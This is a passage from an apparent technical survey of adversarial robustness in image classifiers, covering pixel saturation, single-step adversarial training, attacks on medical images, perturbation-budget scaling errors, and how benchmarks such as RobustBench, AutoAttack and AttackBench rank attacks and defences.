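Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a network can remove an attack's changes by rounding. Two ReLU units per pixel are enough:

T(x) = [ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)] / 0.4

This function returns 0 for any value up to 0.3 and 1 for any value of 0.7 or more. The table shows what happens to three pixels under an attack with the usual budget of 0.3.

| Original value | Values the attack can reach | Output of T |
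|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | Always 0 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | Always 1 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.2 to 0.8 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

If every pixel in an MNIST image were black or white, rounding the pixels would remove the attack before it reached the rest of the network. The grey pixels along the edges of the strokes would still be exposed, and rounding makes those easier to change. Adversarial training can produce this rounding without it being built in. Mądry and colleagues found that filters in the first layer of their robust MNIST network had turned into thresholds.

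Ding and colleagues tested the extreme case by rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1. They trained a network with a method by Wong and Kolter that proves an upper limit on the error any attack within the budget can cause. The network misclassified 2.35% of the rounded digits when there was no attack, and the proven limit under attack was 3.00%, so an attack could add at most 0.65 percentage points. On the original MNIST images, the limit proven with the same method was 37.70%. Part of that gap may come from the proof, since such a limit can be much higher than the error real attacks cause.

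Rounding is far less useful on photographs. CIFAR-10 pixels take values across the whole range, and a network that rounded them to black or white would lose shading it needs to recognise the object.

### Altering the images without changing their meaning

Two datasets usually differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate a cause. Ding and colleagues avoided this problem by making new versions of one dataset. They pushed CIFAR-10 pixels towards black and white with the formula

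x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

where p is the saturation level. At p = 2 the image stays the same, and as p grows every pixel approaches 0 or 1. For each version, they trained a new network and attacked it with images from the same version, always at 8/255.

At level 16 the images look garish but are still recognisable, and networks with ordinary training were almost as accurate as on the originals. Adversarially trained networks were affected much more. Their accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7%, while their accuracy without an attack fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Moving pixels towards mid-grey instead lowered accuracy under attack to 33.0%.

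For example, two pixels with values of 0.49 and 0.51 are 5 grey levels apart, so an attack with a budget of 8 can easily make the darker pixel the brighter one. At saturation level 16, the formula changes the values to 0.19 and 0.81, which are 156 grey levels apart, and the same attack can no longer reverse their order. The budget is still 8, but it is now small compared with the contrast in the image.

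Ding and colleagues blurred the strokes of MNIST digits to create more grey pixels. Ordinary accuracy stayed the same, but robustness at a perturbation budget of 0.3 fell.

Two explanations for these results were tested. One, that saturation leaves less room for perturbations, does not account for the differences in robustness. Saturation moves pixels to the ends of the valid range, where they can move in only one direction. This reduces the volume of allowed perturbations by a factor of about 2²⁹⁹⁰ for a fully saturated CIFAR-10 image. But the differences remained when the attack could go beyond the valid range.

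Their other candidate explanation was the distance between classes, which saturation increases. To test it, they reduced the contrast of the original and the rounded MNIST images until the classes were as close together as in the blurred images. They did not measure this distance with the L∞ norm, which cannot exceed 1 here. The table shows the share of predictions that the attack did not change.

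| Distance between classes | Blurred MNIST | Original MNIST, lower contrast | Rounded MNIST, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Each row has one distance but three different results, so distance is not the whole explanation either. Ding and colleagues did not settle on a cause, but thresholding would explain the order of the columns. In the last row, the rounded images have only two pixel values, about 0.105 and 0.895. An attack of 0.3 can move these to 0.405 and 0.595, which a threshold at 0.5 still separates. The original images have some grey pixels near that threshold, and the blurred images have more.

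Clothing images give a similar result. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows garments in shades of grey. An adversarially trained network classified 81.2% of these images correctly before an attack and 65.3% after it. Ding and colleagues then reduced each garment to its outline, which removed information and lowered the accuracy of a normally trained network from 92.7% to 88.3%. An adversarially trained network scored 87.2% on the outlines before the attack and 86.6% after it, so they were easier to defend even though they were harder to classify.

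Even the brightness of the images affects the results. When Ding and colleagues used gamma correction to make CIFAR-10 images lighter or darker, accuracy under attack varied widely, while accuracy without an attack barely changed. Two datasets of the same objects, photographed at different exposures, could therefore give different results at the same budget.

### The training method can reverse the order

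Adversarial training with many PGD steps is slow, so many researchers use single-step attacks instead. Teymourian and colleagues compared several such methods on PreActResNet-18. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Attack used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% |
| FGSM from a random start | 42.48% | 0.00% | 1.03% |
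| N-FGSM (more noise, no clipping to the budget) | 43.95% | 21.75% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 21.56% | 35.54% |
| PGD, ten steps | 46.15% | 22.88% | 50.70% |

PathMNIST looks almost impossible to defend when networks are trained with N-FGSM, but easier to defend than CIFAR-10 when they are trained with ten-step PGD. Teymourian and colleagues attribute the difficulty of PathMNIST to its fine textures, short distances between classes and uneven class sizes. The bottom row shows that a network can become fairly robust despite all three, so they must matter mainly through their effect on single-step training.

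The near-zero results come from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the attack it trains on but loses its resistance to other attacks. After FGSM training on PathMNIST, the network correctly classified 36.5% of unaltered images, 80.8% of FGSM images and 0.4% of AutoAttack images.

Teymourian and colleagues trace this to the fixed length of the step. The network learns to classify correctly at the distance where the training attacks land, but not at shorter distances. One network trained at a fixed budget kept high accuracy against FGSM at 6/255 but lost much of it at the smaller budget of 2/255. PGD can find the weak region at shorter distances because it does not have to move the full budget in one step.

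Their remedy, SORA, adjusts the step during training. Let g be the gradient at the start of the step, p its signs and g′ the gradient after the step. The method keeps a running average v of

p · g′ / ‖g‖₁

which is 1 if the gradient does not change. It then limits the next step to

min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − v))

and draws the actual step for each pixel value at random between 0 and this limit. At ε = 8/255, the limit starts to shrink when v drops below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at its maximum after the first few batches, but on PathMNIST it kept changing. The loss evidently curves more sharply around PathMNIST images, so a single step of 8 grey levels is more likely to overshoot.

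Other changes to training also improve robustness more on some datasets than on others. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 54.4% to 62.4% on SVHN but only from 46.6% to 49.0% on CIFAR-10.

Failed training can look like perfect robustness. In several of the PathMNIST runs by Teymourian and colleagues, the network's accuracy was exactly 18.64% on unaltered images and under every attack. A network that gives every image the same label would produce this result. Such a network is useless, even though the attack success rate among the images it classifies correctly is zero.

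### More classes, similar classes and larger images

Each added class gives an untargeted attack another way to succeed. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a fairly controlled comparison because they have the same image size and number of training images. With the same network and training, the attack removed 44% of the accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 57% on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class, which may also weaken networks trained on it.

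Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, varied the number of classes within one collection of chest X-rays. Their two-class version contained X-rays with no finding and X-rays with a collapsed lung. They added lung masses for the three-class version and nodules for the four-class version. These are the results for FGSM at 0.3/255:

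| Classes | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.0% | 16.3% | 83% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 10.1% | 89% |
| 4 | 84.3% | 3.0% | 96% |

The trend holds after allowing for clean error. But a nodule is essentially a smaller mass, so the last step added a class that is easy to confuse with an existing one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity. At 1/255, the iterative attacks fooled all three networks on every image, so the difference between the versions disappeared for those attacks.

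Having only a few, dissimilar classes in a dataset does not by itself protect an undefended network. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD with a budget of only 1.3 grey levels reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 93.5% to 7.9%.

The effect of image size is harder to isolate because larger images usually come with different content. Theory and experiments with resized images suggest that ordinary networks become easier to fool as the number of pixels grows, and that adversarial training weakens this effect. Results from Teymourian and colleagues, who also trained PreActResNet-18 with SORA on ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels), are consistent with this. AutoAttack at 8/255 removed 68% of the model's accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 61% on CIFAR-100, which also has 100 classes. That difference is modest given that the ImageNet-100 images have 49 times as many values,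 and it rests on a single ImageNet-100 training run.

### Budgets before and after input scaling

Most programs rescale an image before passing it to the network, and a budget means something different on each side of that step. Suppose the program subtracts a mean m from each value and divides by s:

z = (x − m) / s

A change of ε in z is then a change of only s · ε in x. The table shows how much change a budget entered as 8/255 actually allows in an image whose original values run from 0 to 1.

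| Scale on which the program applies the budget | s | Real change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Standardised with a standard deviation of 0.225 | 0.225 | 1.8 |

The usual standard deviations for ImageNet are close to 0.225, so an attack that ignores scaling can end up changing pixels by less than a quarter of its stated budget. If a researcher scales two datasets differently, this error can look like a difference in robustness between them.

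Clipping can cause the opposite error. If a program scales an image to run from −1 to 1 but clips the attacked version to between 0 and 1, it turns every pixel darker than mid-grey into mid-grey. This changes pixels by up to about 127 grey levels whatever the budget, so the attack will appear very strong even at a tiny ε.

To prevent both errors, researchers can apply the budget to the original pixel values and move the scaling inside the network. A quick check is to save the attacked image and measure its largest difference from the original in grey levels.

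### Medical images

Ma and colleagues concluded in 2019 that medical images are easier to attack than photographs. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on three two-class tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal images, a collapsed lung in X-rays, and melanoma in skin images. At a budget of 1/255, PGD reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0.0% on the retinal images, from 94.0% to 0.0% on the X-rays, and from 87.6% to 0.4% on the skin images. FGSM was nearly as damaging on the retinal images and X-rays, but the skin network kept 30.0% accuracy.

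For comparison, they cited earlier work in which attacks on photographs needed more than 8/255. Those attacks aimed for one particular wrong label among many, whereas a two-class task has only one wrong label. Untargeted attacks on photographs also succeed at 1/255, as Redgrave and Czajka found with birds. The evidence that medical images are unusually vulnerable at 1/255 is therefore weak. At 0.3/255, PGD still reduced the two-class X-ray network's accuracy to 0.6%, but an ordinary 8-bit file cannot store a change that small.

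The exact size of the budgets is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues scaled their pixel values to between −1 and 1 and did not state whether ε applies before or after scaling. If it applies after, a budget of 1/255 is half a grey level.

They suggest that medical images have textures that draw the network's attention to irrelevant areas, and that ResNet-50 is too complex for such simple tasks. In plots for example images, the loss rose much more steeply around medical images than around photographs. They did not test the idea about complexity, which would have required training smaller networks on the same images. They also found that the attacks were easy to detect from the network's internal activations. One simple detector achieved an area under the ROC curve above 98%, where 50% is chance. A budget that is more than enough to fool a medical classifier may therefore still be too large to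 escape automatic detection.

In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues adjusted the budget to the dataset. They kept 8/255 for colour images but used 3/255 for TissueMNIST, which contains greyscale microscope images of kidney cells. They wanted the changes to remain imperceptible and feared that a larger budget might distort an image enough to change its true label. They relied on their own judgement to choose the budget and illustrated the choice with sample images. MNIST digits are also 28 × 28 greyscale images, but their customary budget is about 25 times as large.

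The smaller budget of 3/255 makes TissueMNIST look robust. PGD reduced the accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 trained with two-step adversarial training from 59.4% to 48.3%, a relative loss of 19%, compared with 43% on PathMNIST at 8/255. Because the budgets differ, these figures do not show that kidney cells are easier to defend than colorectal tissue. Even at 3/255, an undefended network's accuracy on TissueMNIST fell from 70.5% to zero.

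### A flat curve on four medical datasets

In most experiments, a larger budget makes transfer attacks succeed more often. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, found that it made almost no difference. They ran seven attacks, including FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM, on PathMNIST, DermaMNIST (skin images), RetinaMNIST (retina images) and the chest X-rays of CheXpert. When they raised the budget 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the transfer success rate between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. For transfer between transformers, the rate stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%.

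Curl and colleagues concluded that attack success has little to do with the size or visibility of the perturbation. But errors that the networks make without any attack could produce the same flat curve. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and not trained further, so they had learned to recognise objects like dogs and teapots, not types of tissue. The researchers do not explain how they matched the networks' outputs to the medical labels. They also counted every misclassified image as a success, including images that the networks may have misclassified without an attack.

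Their text gives no accuracy on unaltered images, so this explanation remains an inference. Its possible effect is easy to calculate. If images that were already wrong stay wrong, removing an assumed clean error from the reported rates leaves these success rates among correctly classified images:

| Assumed clean error | Success at 2/255 | Success at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| 50% | 51% | 58% |
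| 75% | 2% | 16% |

With a clean error of 75%, an eightfold increase in real success would appear as a rise of 3.5 points. An error that high is plausible for networks that never learned the task. Random guessing would be wrong 89% of the time on PathMNIST (nine classes), 86% on the skin images (seven classes) and 80% on the retina images (five classes). CheXpert is harder to judge because one X-ray can have several labels. Under the same assumption about images that were already wrong, the average clean error of the convolutional networks cannot be much above 75.5%, because the reported rate at 2/255 would then have been higher.

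All six attacks that used a single surrogate also had nearly identical transfer rates, between 80.5% and 81.4%. Their strengths differ much more on ImageNet, where momentum roughly doubles the transfer rate of I-FGSM at the usual settings and variance tuning raises it further. Such similar rates would be expected if most of the attacks' successes were errors that the networks made anyway. The transformers also had a success rate of 100% on CheXpert in both white-box and transfer tests, which is hard to explain by transfer alone.

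The remaining attack combined gradients from several networks and reached 92.3%. Curl and colleagues say it used all the surrogates in a family, and the targets came from the same family. If the target was one of those surrogates, the attack was partly white-box, which would explain why its white-box rate was almost the same, at 93.4%.

Clean error explains only part of the results. White-box attacks on the convolutional networks succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time, well above the transfer rates on the same networks, so the perturbations must have changed many predictions. The white-box curve is probably flat because a budget of 2/255 is already enough to fool most undefended networks. Input scaling cannot explain either curve. The images ranged from −1 to 1, so the real budgets may have been half the stated ones, but the largest would still have been 16 times the smallest.

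Testing the networks on unaltered images, which is a budget of zero, would settle the question. If the networks misclassify about three quarters of these images, the attack did not cause most of the reported transfer successes. This would also explain the study's low correlations between success and image quality, because errors that occur without an attack cannot depend on how much the attack distorts the image.

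## What standard benchmarks show and what their fixed settings hide

Google Brain's NIPS 2017 contest tested momentum against defences that other teams had built, and MI-FGSM won both attack tracks. Later benchmarks test many more attacks and models, but usually at one budget. Fixing the images, models and budget lets researchers compare results from different groups, though a ranking may hold only for those settings.

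### The NIPS 2017 contest

Teams could enter an untargeted attack, a targeted attack or a defence, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. They divided the 5,000 secret images into batches of 100 and drew a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 at random for each batch. They gave each attack program the budget and 500 seconds per batch, then clipped its images to the budget. An untargeted attack earned a point whenever a defence mislabelled an altered image, and its score was the share of all possible points.

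Dong and colleagues entered MI-FGSM in the contest reported by Kurakin and colleagues, using ten steps, a decay factor of 1 and the averaged logits of eight networks. Their attack scored 78.2%, against 77.7% for the runner-up and 34.6% for FGSM, the best of the organisers' baselines.

The winning attack's margin over FGSM overstates how much momentum helped, because the attack also used eight surrogate models. One of them was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, apparently the same network that the organisers had supplied as a baseline defence. The attack was therefore partly white-box against any team that built its defence on that network.

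The targeted track is even weaker evidence. The winners found that their targeted images did not transfer at all, so they attacked well-known public networks directly. Their score of 40.2%, against 36.9% for second place, probably reflects how many teams had built defences on those networks. They also replaced the sign function with rounding. After scaling each gradient by its standard deviation, they rounded each pixel's running sum to a whole number from −2 to 2 and moved the pixel by that many steps. A pixel with a sum of 1.7 moved two steps and one with a sum of 0.3 did not move, so the attack kept some of the information about gradient size that a sign step discards.

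Averaging over defences hid large differences. Against the defence that resisted it best, the winning untargeted attack succeeded only 13.6% of the time, while the runner-up never fell below 34.1%. The defence track had a similar reversal:

| Defence | Average accuracy over all attacks | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2nd place | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24th place | 87.2% | 53.6% |

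The 24th-placed entry would better defend a real system against an attacker who can pick the best attack. The scores also combine all four budgets, so they do not show whether the winning attack led at a budget of 4 as well as at 16.

### Transfer attacks at a budget of 16

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark of more than 100 transfer attacks. For most of the untargeted attacks, they used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255, ten steps of 1.6/255 and the ImageNet-compatible set. They tested the adversarial images on 13 targets: four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. One target was ResNet-50 itself, which the iterative attacks fool almost every time, so the table also gives an average over the other 12.

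| Attack | Average over 13 targets | Average without ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.3% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM | 27.7% | 21.7% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 33.1% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7% | 48.8% | 41.9% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 47.6% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% | 60.9% |

Leaving out the surrogate widens FGSM's lead over I-FGSM from under three points to seven. It also increases the benefit of momentum from 10.6 points to 11.5.

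The last two attacks in the table, MEF and OPS, rely on much more than momentum. MEF searches for a perturbation whose loss stays high at every nearby point it samples, so a small difference between surrogate and target is less likely to undo the attack. OPS uses many altered copies, which has much the same effect as attacking many slightly different surrogates.

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can need very different amounts of computation. In ten steps, VMI-FGSM at its usual setting computes 210 gradients, while MI-FGSM computes ten. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation each attack uses.

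On a shared test, 10 of the 21 gradient-based attacks that came after VMI-FGSM scored below it. AdaMSI-FGM, which Long and colleagues designed to fix the convergence problem of sign steps, averaged 39.9%, barely above MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues blame this limited progress on unfair comparisons, in which researchers had tested new attacks only against weak older ones.

The weaker attacks are hard to judge from their scores against the adversarially trained target, because those scores include the model's clean error. The lowest score for any untargeted attack in the benchmark against this model was 38.4%, so its clean error can be no higher than that if the images it already misclassified stayed misclassified. If the clean error were 38%, the success rate among correctly classified images would be about 3% for I-FGSM, 4% for MI-FGSM and 37% for OPS. If it were 30%, the rates would be about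 14%, 15% and 44%. Momentum adds less than 1.5 points in either case.

Clean error hardly affects targeted attacks, because a model's ordinary mistakes seldom fall on the class the attacker chose. Of the 25 targeted attacks in the benchmark, 24 succeeded against this model on at most 0.3% of images. The other, OPS, succeeded on 45.2%, which is hard to explain because its success rate was only 19.7% against VGG-16, an undefended network.

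The average also depends on the choice of targets. TIM, an attack that smooths the gradient so that it works on slightly shifted images, averaged 38.8%, almost the same as MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM did better on the seven unseen networks with ordinary training (34.3% to 31.1%), and TIM did better on the five defences (37.7% to 31.5%). Adding two more defences to the targets would have given TIM a clear lead, while adding two more ordinary networks would have put MI-FGSM level or ahead.

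At a budget of 16, OPS fooled all the convolutional networks more than 98% of the time, so a stronger attack could score only slightly higher on them. Tests at 4 or 8 would separate the strongest attacks better, but might leave the weaker ones indistinguishable.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench* that they set it up because thousands of papers had left it unclear which defences work. The attacks are mostly white-box and use the usual L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy over all the test images.

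The standard test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD, which has a momentum term, with the cross-entropy loss.
- A targeted Auto-PGD with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, which still gives useful gradients when the model is very confident.
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the model's prediction changes.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients.

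An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail on it. For example, if a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and the first attack breaks 30 of those, the second breaks four more, the third breaks another one and the fourth breaks none, robust accuracy is 55%. This measure is stricter than the worst-case score in the 2017 contest, which used the single attack that did best across all the images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic convergence checks and the variety of its attacks.

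Fixed attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one model. Croce and colleagues therefore restrict the leaderboard to models that generally have usable gradients, make no random choices and do not run an optimisation for each prediction. They also accept results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular defence.

An adaptive attack decided first place on CIFAR-10. In April 2026 the two leading entries on RobustBench were:

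| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse is an operator that suppresses small deviations of a network's features from their average. Under AutoAttack alone, a network using it would have ranked first by about 1.6 points. A version of Auto-PGD that used an approximate gradient for the operator lowered the network's accuracy by 2.2 points and moved it to second place. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout, so the change in ranking came entirely from the attack.

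The scoring rule can also affect how models rank. The model in 11th place has a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%, while the model in 12th has 88.74% and 66.10%. The attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attacks broke, is therefore 27.8% for the higher-ranked model and only 25.5% for the lower-ranked one. Robust accuracy is the better measure for someone who wants the most correct answers under attack, while the attack success rate better measures how much damage the attack does.

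On CIFAR-100, also at 8/255, the top score on RobustBench was 42.66%. For ImageNet at 4/255, *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, gives a range of 26% to 64% for defended models, including 62.12% for a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse. The best ImageNet score may be higher, since the study's range for CIFAR-10 also stops at 64%, almost ten points below the RobustBench leader. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* also reports record ImageNet accuracy for a very large transformer trained on web-scale data.

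*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 4/255. One wide residual network scored 48.4% under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while a small XCiT transformer scored 46.0% and 43.1%. The residual network was therefore more accurate than the transformer under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack, although the gap under AutoAttack was only seven images.

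None of these scores measures transfer or visible distortion. The leaderboard also doesn't show whether a model with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 would have 50% or 20% at 16/255.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Researchers can avoid choosing a budget by finding the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge scored defences this way, using Tiny ImageNet and the L2 norm. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry, whose mean perturbation was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

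Some attacks search directly for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify an image. Fast minimum-norm (FMN) raises its perturbation limit while the model is still right and lowers it once the model is wrong, so it settles near the decision boundary. Rerunning a fixed-budget attack at different budgets can also find the minimum. If the attack succeeds at 8, fails at 4, succeeds at 6 and fails at 5, the smallest successful budget in whole grey levels is 6.

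Let d be the smallest successful perturbation for an image, with d = 0 if the model was wrong from the start. If success at one budget implies success at every larger one, then

success rate at budget ε = share of images with d ≤ ε

A fixed-budget benchmark gives one point on this curve. The median of d is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%, and the mean of d is the area under the corresponding curve of accuracy against budget.

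Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, used that area to rank 102 implementations of 20 white-box attacks in 2025. They limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and searched for the smallest successful budget when the attack did not do so itself. They then combined all the attacks into an ideal one by taking the smallest perturbation that any of them had found for each image. An attack's optimality is

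(ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack fools the model on every image, and A and A* are the areas under the accuracy curves for the attack and the ideal attack, up to ε₀. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the ideal on every image.

For example, suppose that a model classifies three images correctly and that two attacks need these perturbations to fool it:

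| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area up to ε₀ = 7 | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| Second attack | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4.67 | 0.78 |
| Ideal attack | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4.00 | 1 |

The first attack's perturbation of 8 counts as 7 because the area stops there.

Under the L∞ norm, targeted Auto-PGD scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97.5%. I-FGSM, which has no momentum, scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on ImageNet, where untargeted Auto-PGD scored 97.0%. FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all the best attacks normalised the gradient and many adapted their step size, but only a few used momentum or the Adam optimiser. This does not conflict with the results on transfer, because momentum helps an attack computed on one network to fool another, while an attacker with the target's gradients can find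 small perturbations without it.

The choice of implementation often mattered more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97.0%, while the original code scored 39.1%. The two versions used different loss functions by default, which may explain the gap. A researcher who tested a defence with the weaker version could greatly overestimate its robustness.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also proposes combining minimum-norm attacks to evaluate robustness. This makes sense because no single attack was best on every image in the tests by Cinà and colleagues.

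Minimum-norm scores are harder to interpret for transfer attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* describes a binary search over budgets for each attack, including momentum attacks on unseen models, with ten steps per run. But a real transfer attacker gets no feedback from the target and must choose a budget in advance. If an image fools the target at 8 but not at 16, the search still counts it as a success at 8 and every larger budget. Running the whole test set separately at each budget avoids this problem.

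### When two success curves cross

Suppose attack A works quickly on easy images but soon stops improving, while attack B needs a larger budget and eventually fools the target on nearly every image.

| Budget (grey levels) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 20% | 38% | 55% | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| Attack B | 5% | 15% | 40% | 62% | 78% | 92% |

Attack A leads by 15 points at a perturbation budget of 8, but attack B leads by 13 at a budget of 16. A paper that tested only one of these budgets could report its result accurately and still mislead readers about the other.

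Combining several budgets into one score doesn't settle whether A or B is better, because the ranking depends on how the budgets are weighted and what range they cover. The contest's rule weights 4, 8, 12 and 16 equally, which gives 55% for A and 49% for B. The rule used by Wang and colleagues puts all the weight on 16, which ranks B first. A has the lower median, reaching 50% success at a budget of about 7, compared with about 10 for B. If the points are joined by straight lines starting from zero, average success over budgets up to 16 is 47% for A and 39% for B. Extending the range to 24 changes the averages to 53% and 54%, which puts B ahead.

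Comparing the attacks at equal success rates has the same problem. Attack A needs a smaller budget than B to reach 50%, but to reach 65% it needs 16 and B needs about 13.

Measured curves cross too, as those for FGSM and I-FGSM did at a budget of about 48 in the 2016 tests on Inception-v3. The ranking of two defences can also reverse when the budget or the number of attack steps changes.

### Choosing and reporting a test

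| Benchmark | Budget | Score | What it is suited to finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 contest | 4, 8, 12 or 16, at random | Average over submitted defences | Which attack fools a varied group of unseen defences most often |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Average over 13 targets | Which attack transfers best when the budget is large |
| RobustBench | 8 for CIFAR-10, 4 for ImageNet | Accuracy after several attacks | Which model keeps the most accuracy within a stated limit |
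| Cinà and colleagues | Smallest that succeeds | Area under the accuracy curve | Which white-box attack finds the smallest perturbations |

The most useful addition to the usual comparison of MI-FGSM with I-FGSM would be to run both attacks at budgets of 0, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 and plot their success rates by budget, separately for each target. The run at zero gives the clean error. A second plot, of success rate against the perturbation's actual L2 size or LPIPS, would show how much of momentum's advantage remains after accounting for its larger perturbations.

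To interpret the curve, a reader needs to know the budget's units, whether the budget applies before or after input scaling, the step size and number of steps at each budget, and the number of gradient computations. If the researchers tuned any of these settings on the target models, they should say so and test on images they didn't use for tuning. They should also report results on the surrogate in a separate column and exclude them from the average.

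A model's name doesn't identify its weights either. Wang and colleagues point out that newer downloadable weights for the ResNet family were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so two papers that report attacks on "ResNet-50" may have used different weights. They also recommend saving the altered images as ordinary files before testing them, which rounds pixel values to whole numbers. If a pixel takes nine steps of 1.6 grey levels in one direction and one in the other, it ends 12.8 levels from its original value, and an 8-bit file stores the change as 13. This rounding is small relative to a budget of 16, but at a budget of 1 it can erase a perturbation or double it.

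With 1,000 images and a success rate near 40%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Detecting a small difference between two attacks therefore requires either more images or a count, for each attack, of the images that only it fooled.
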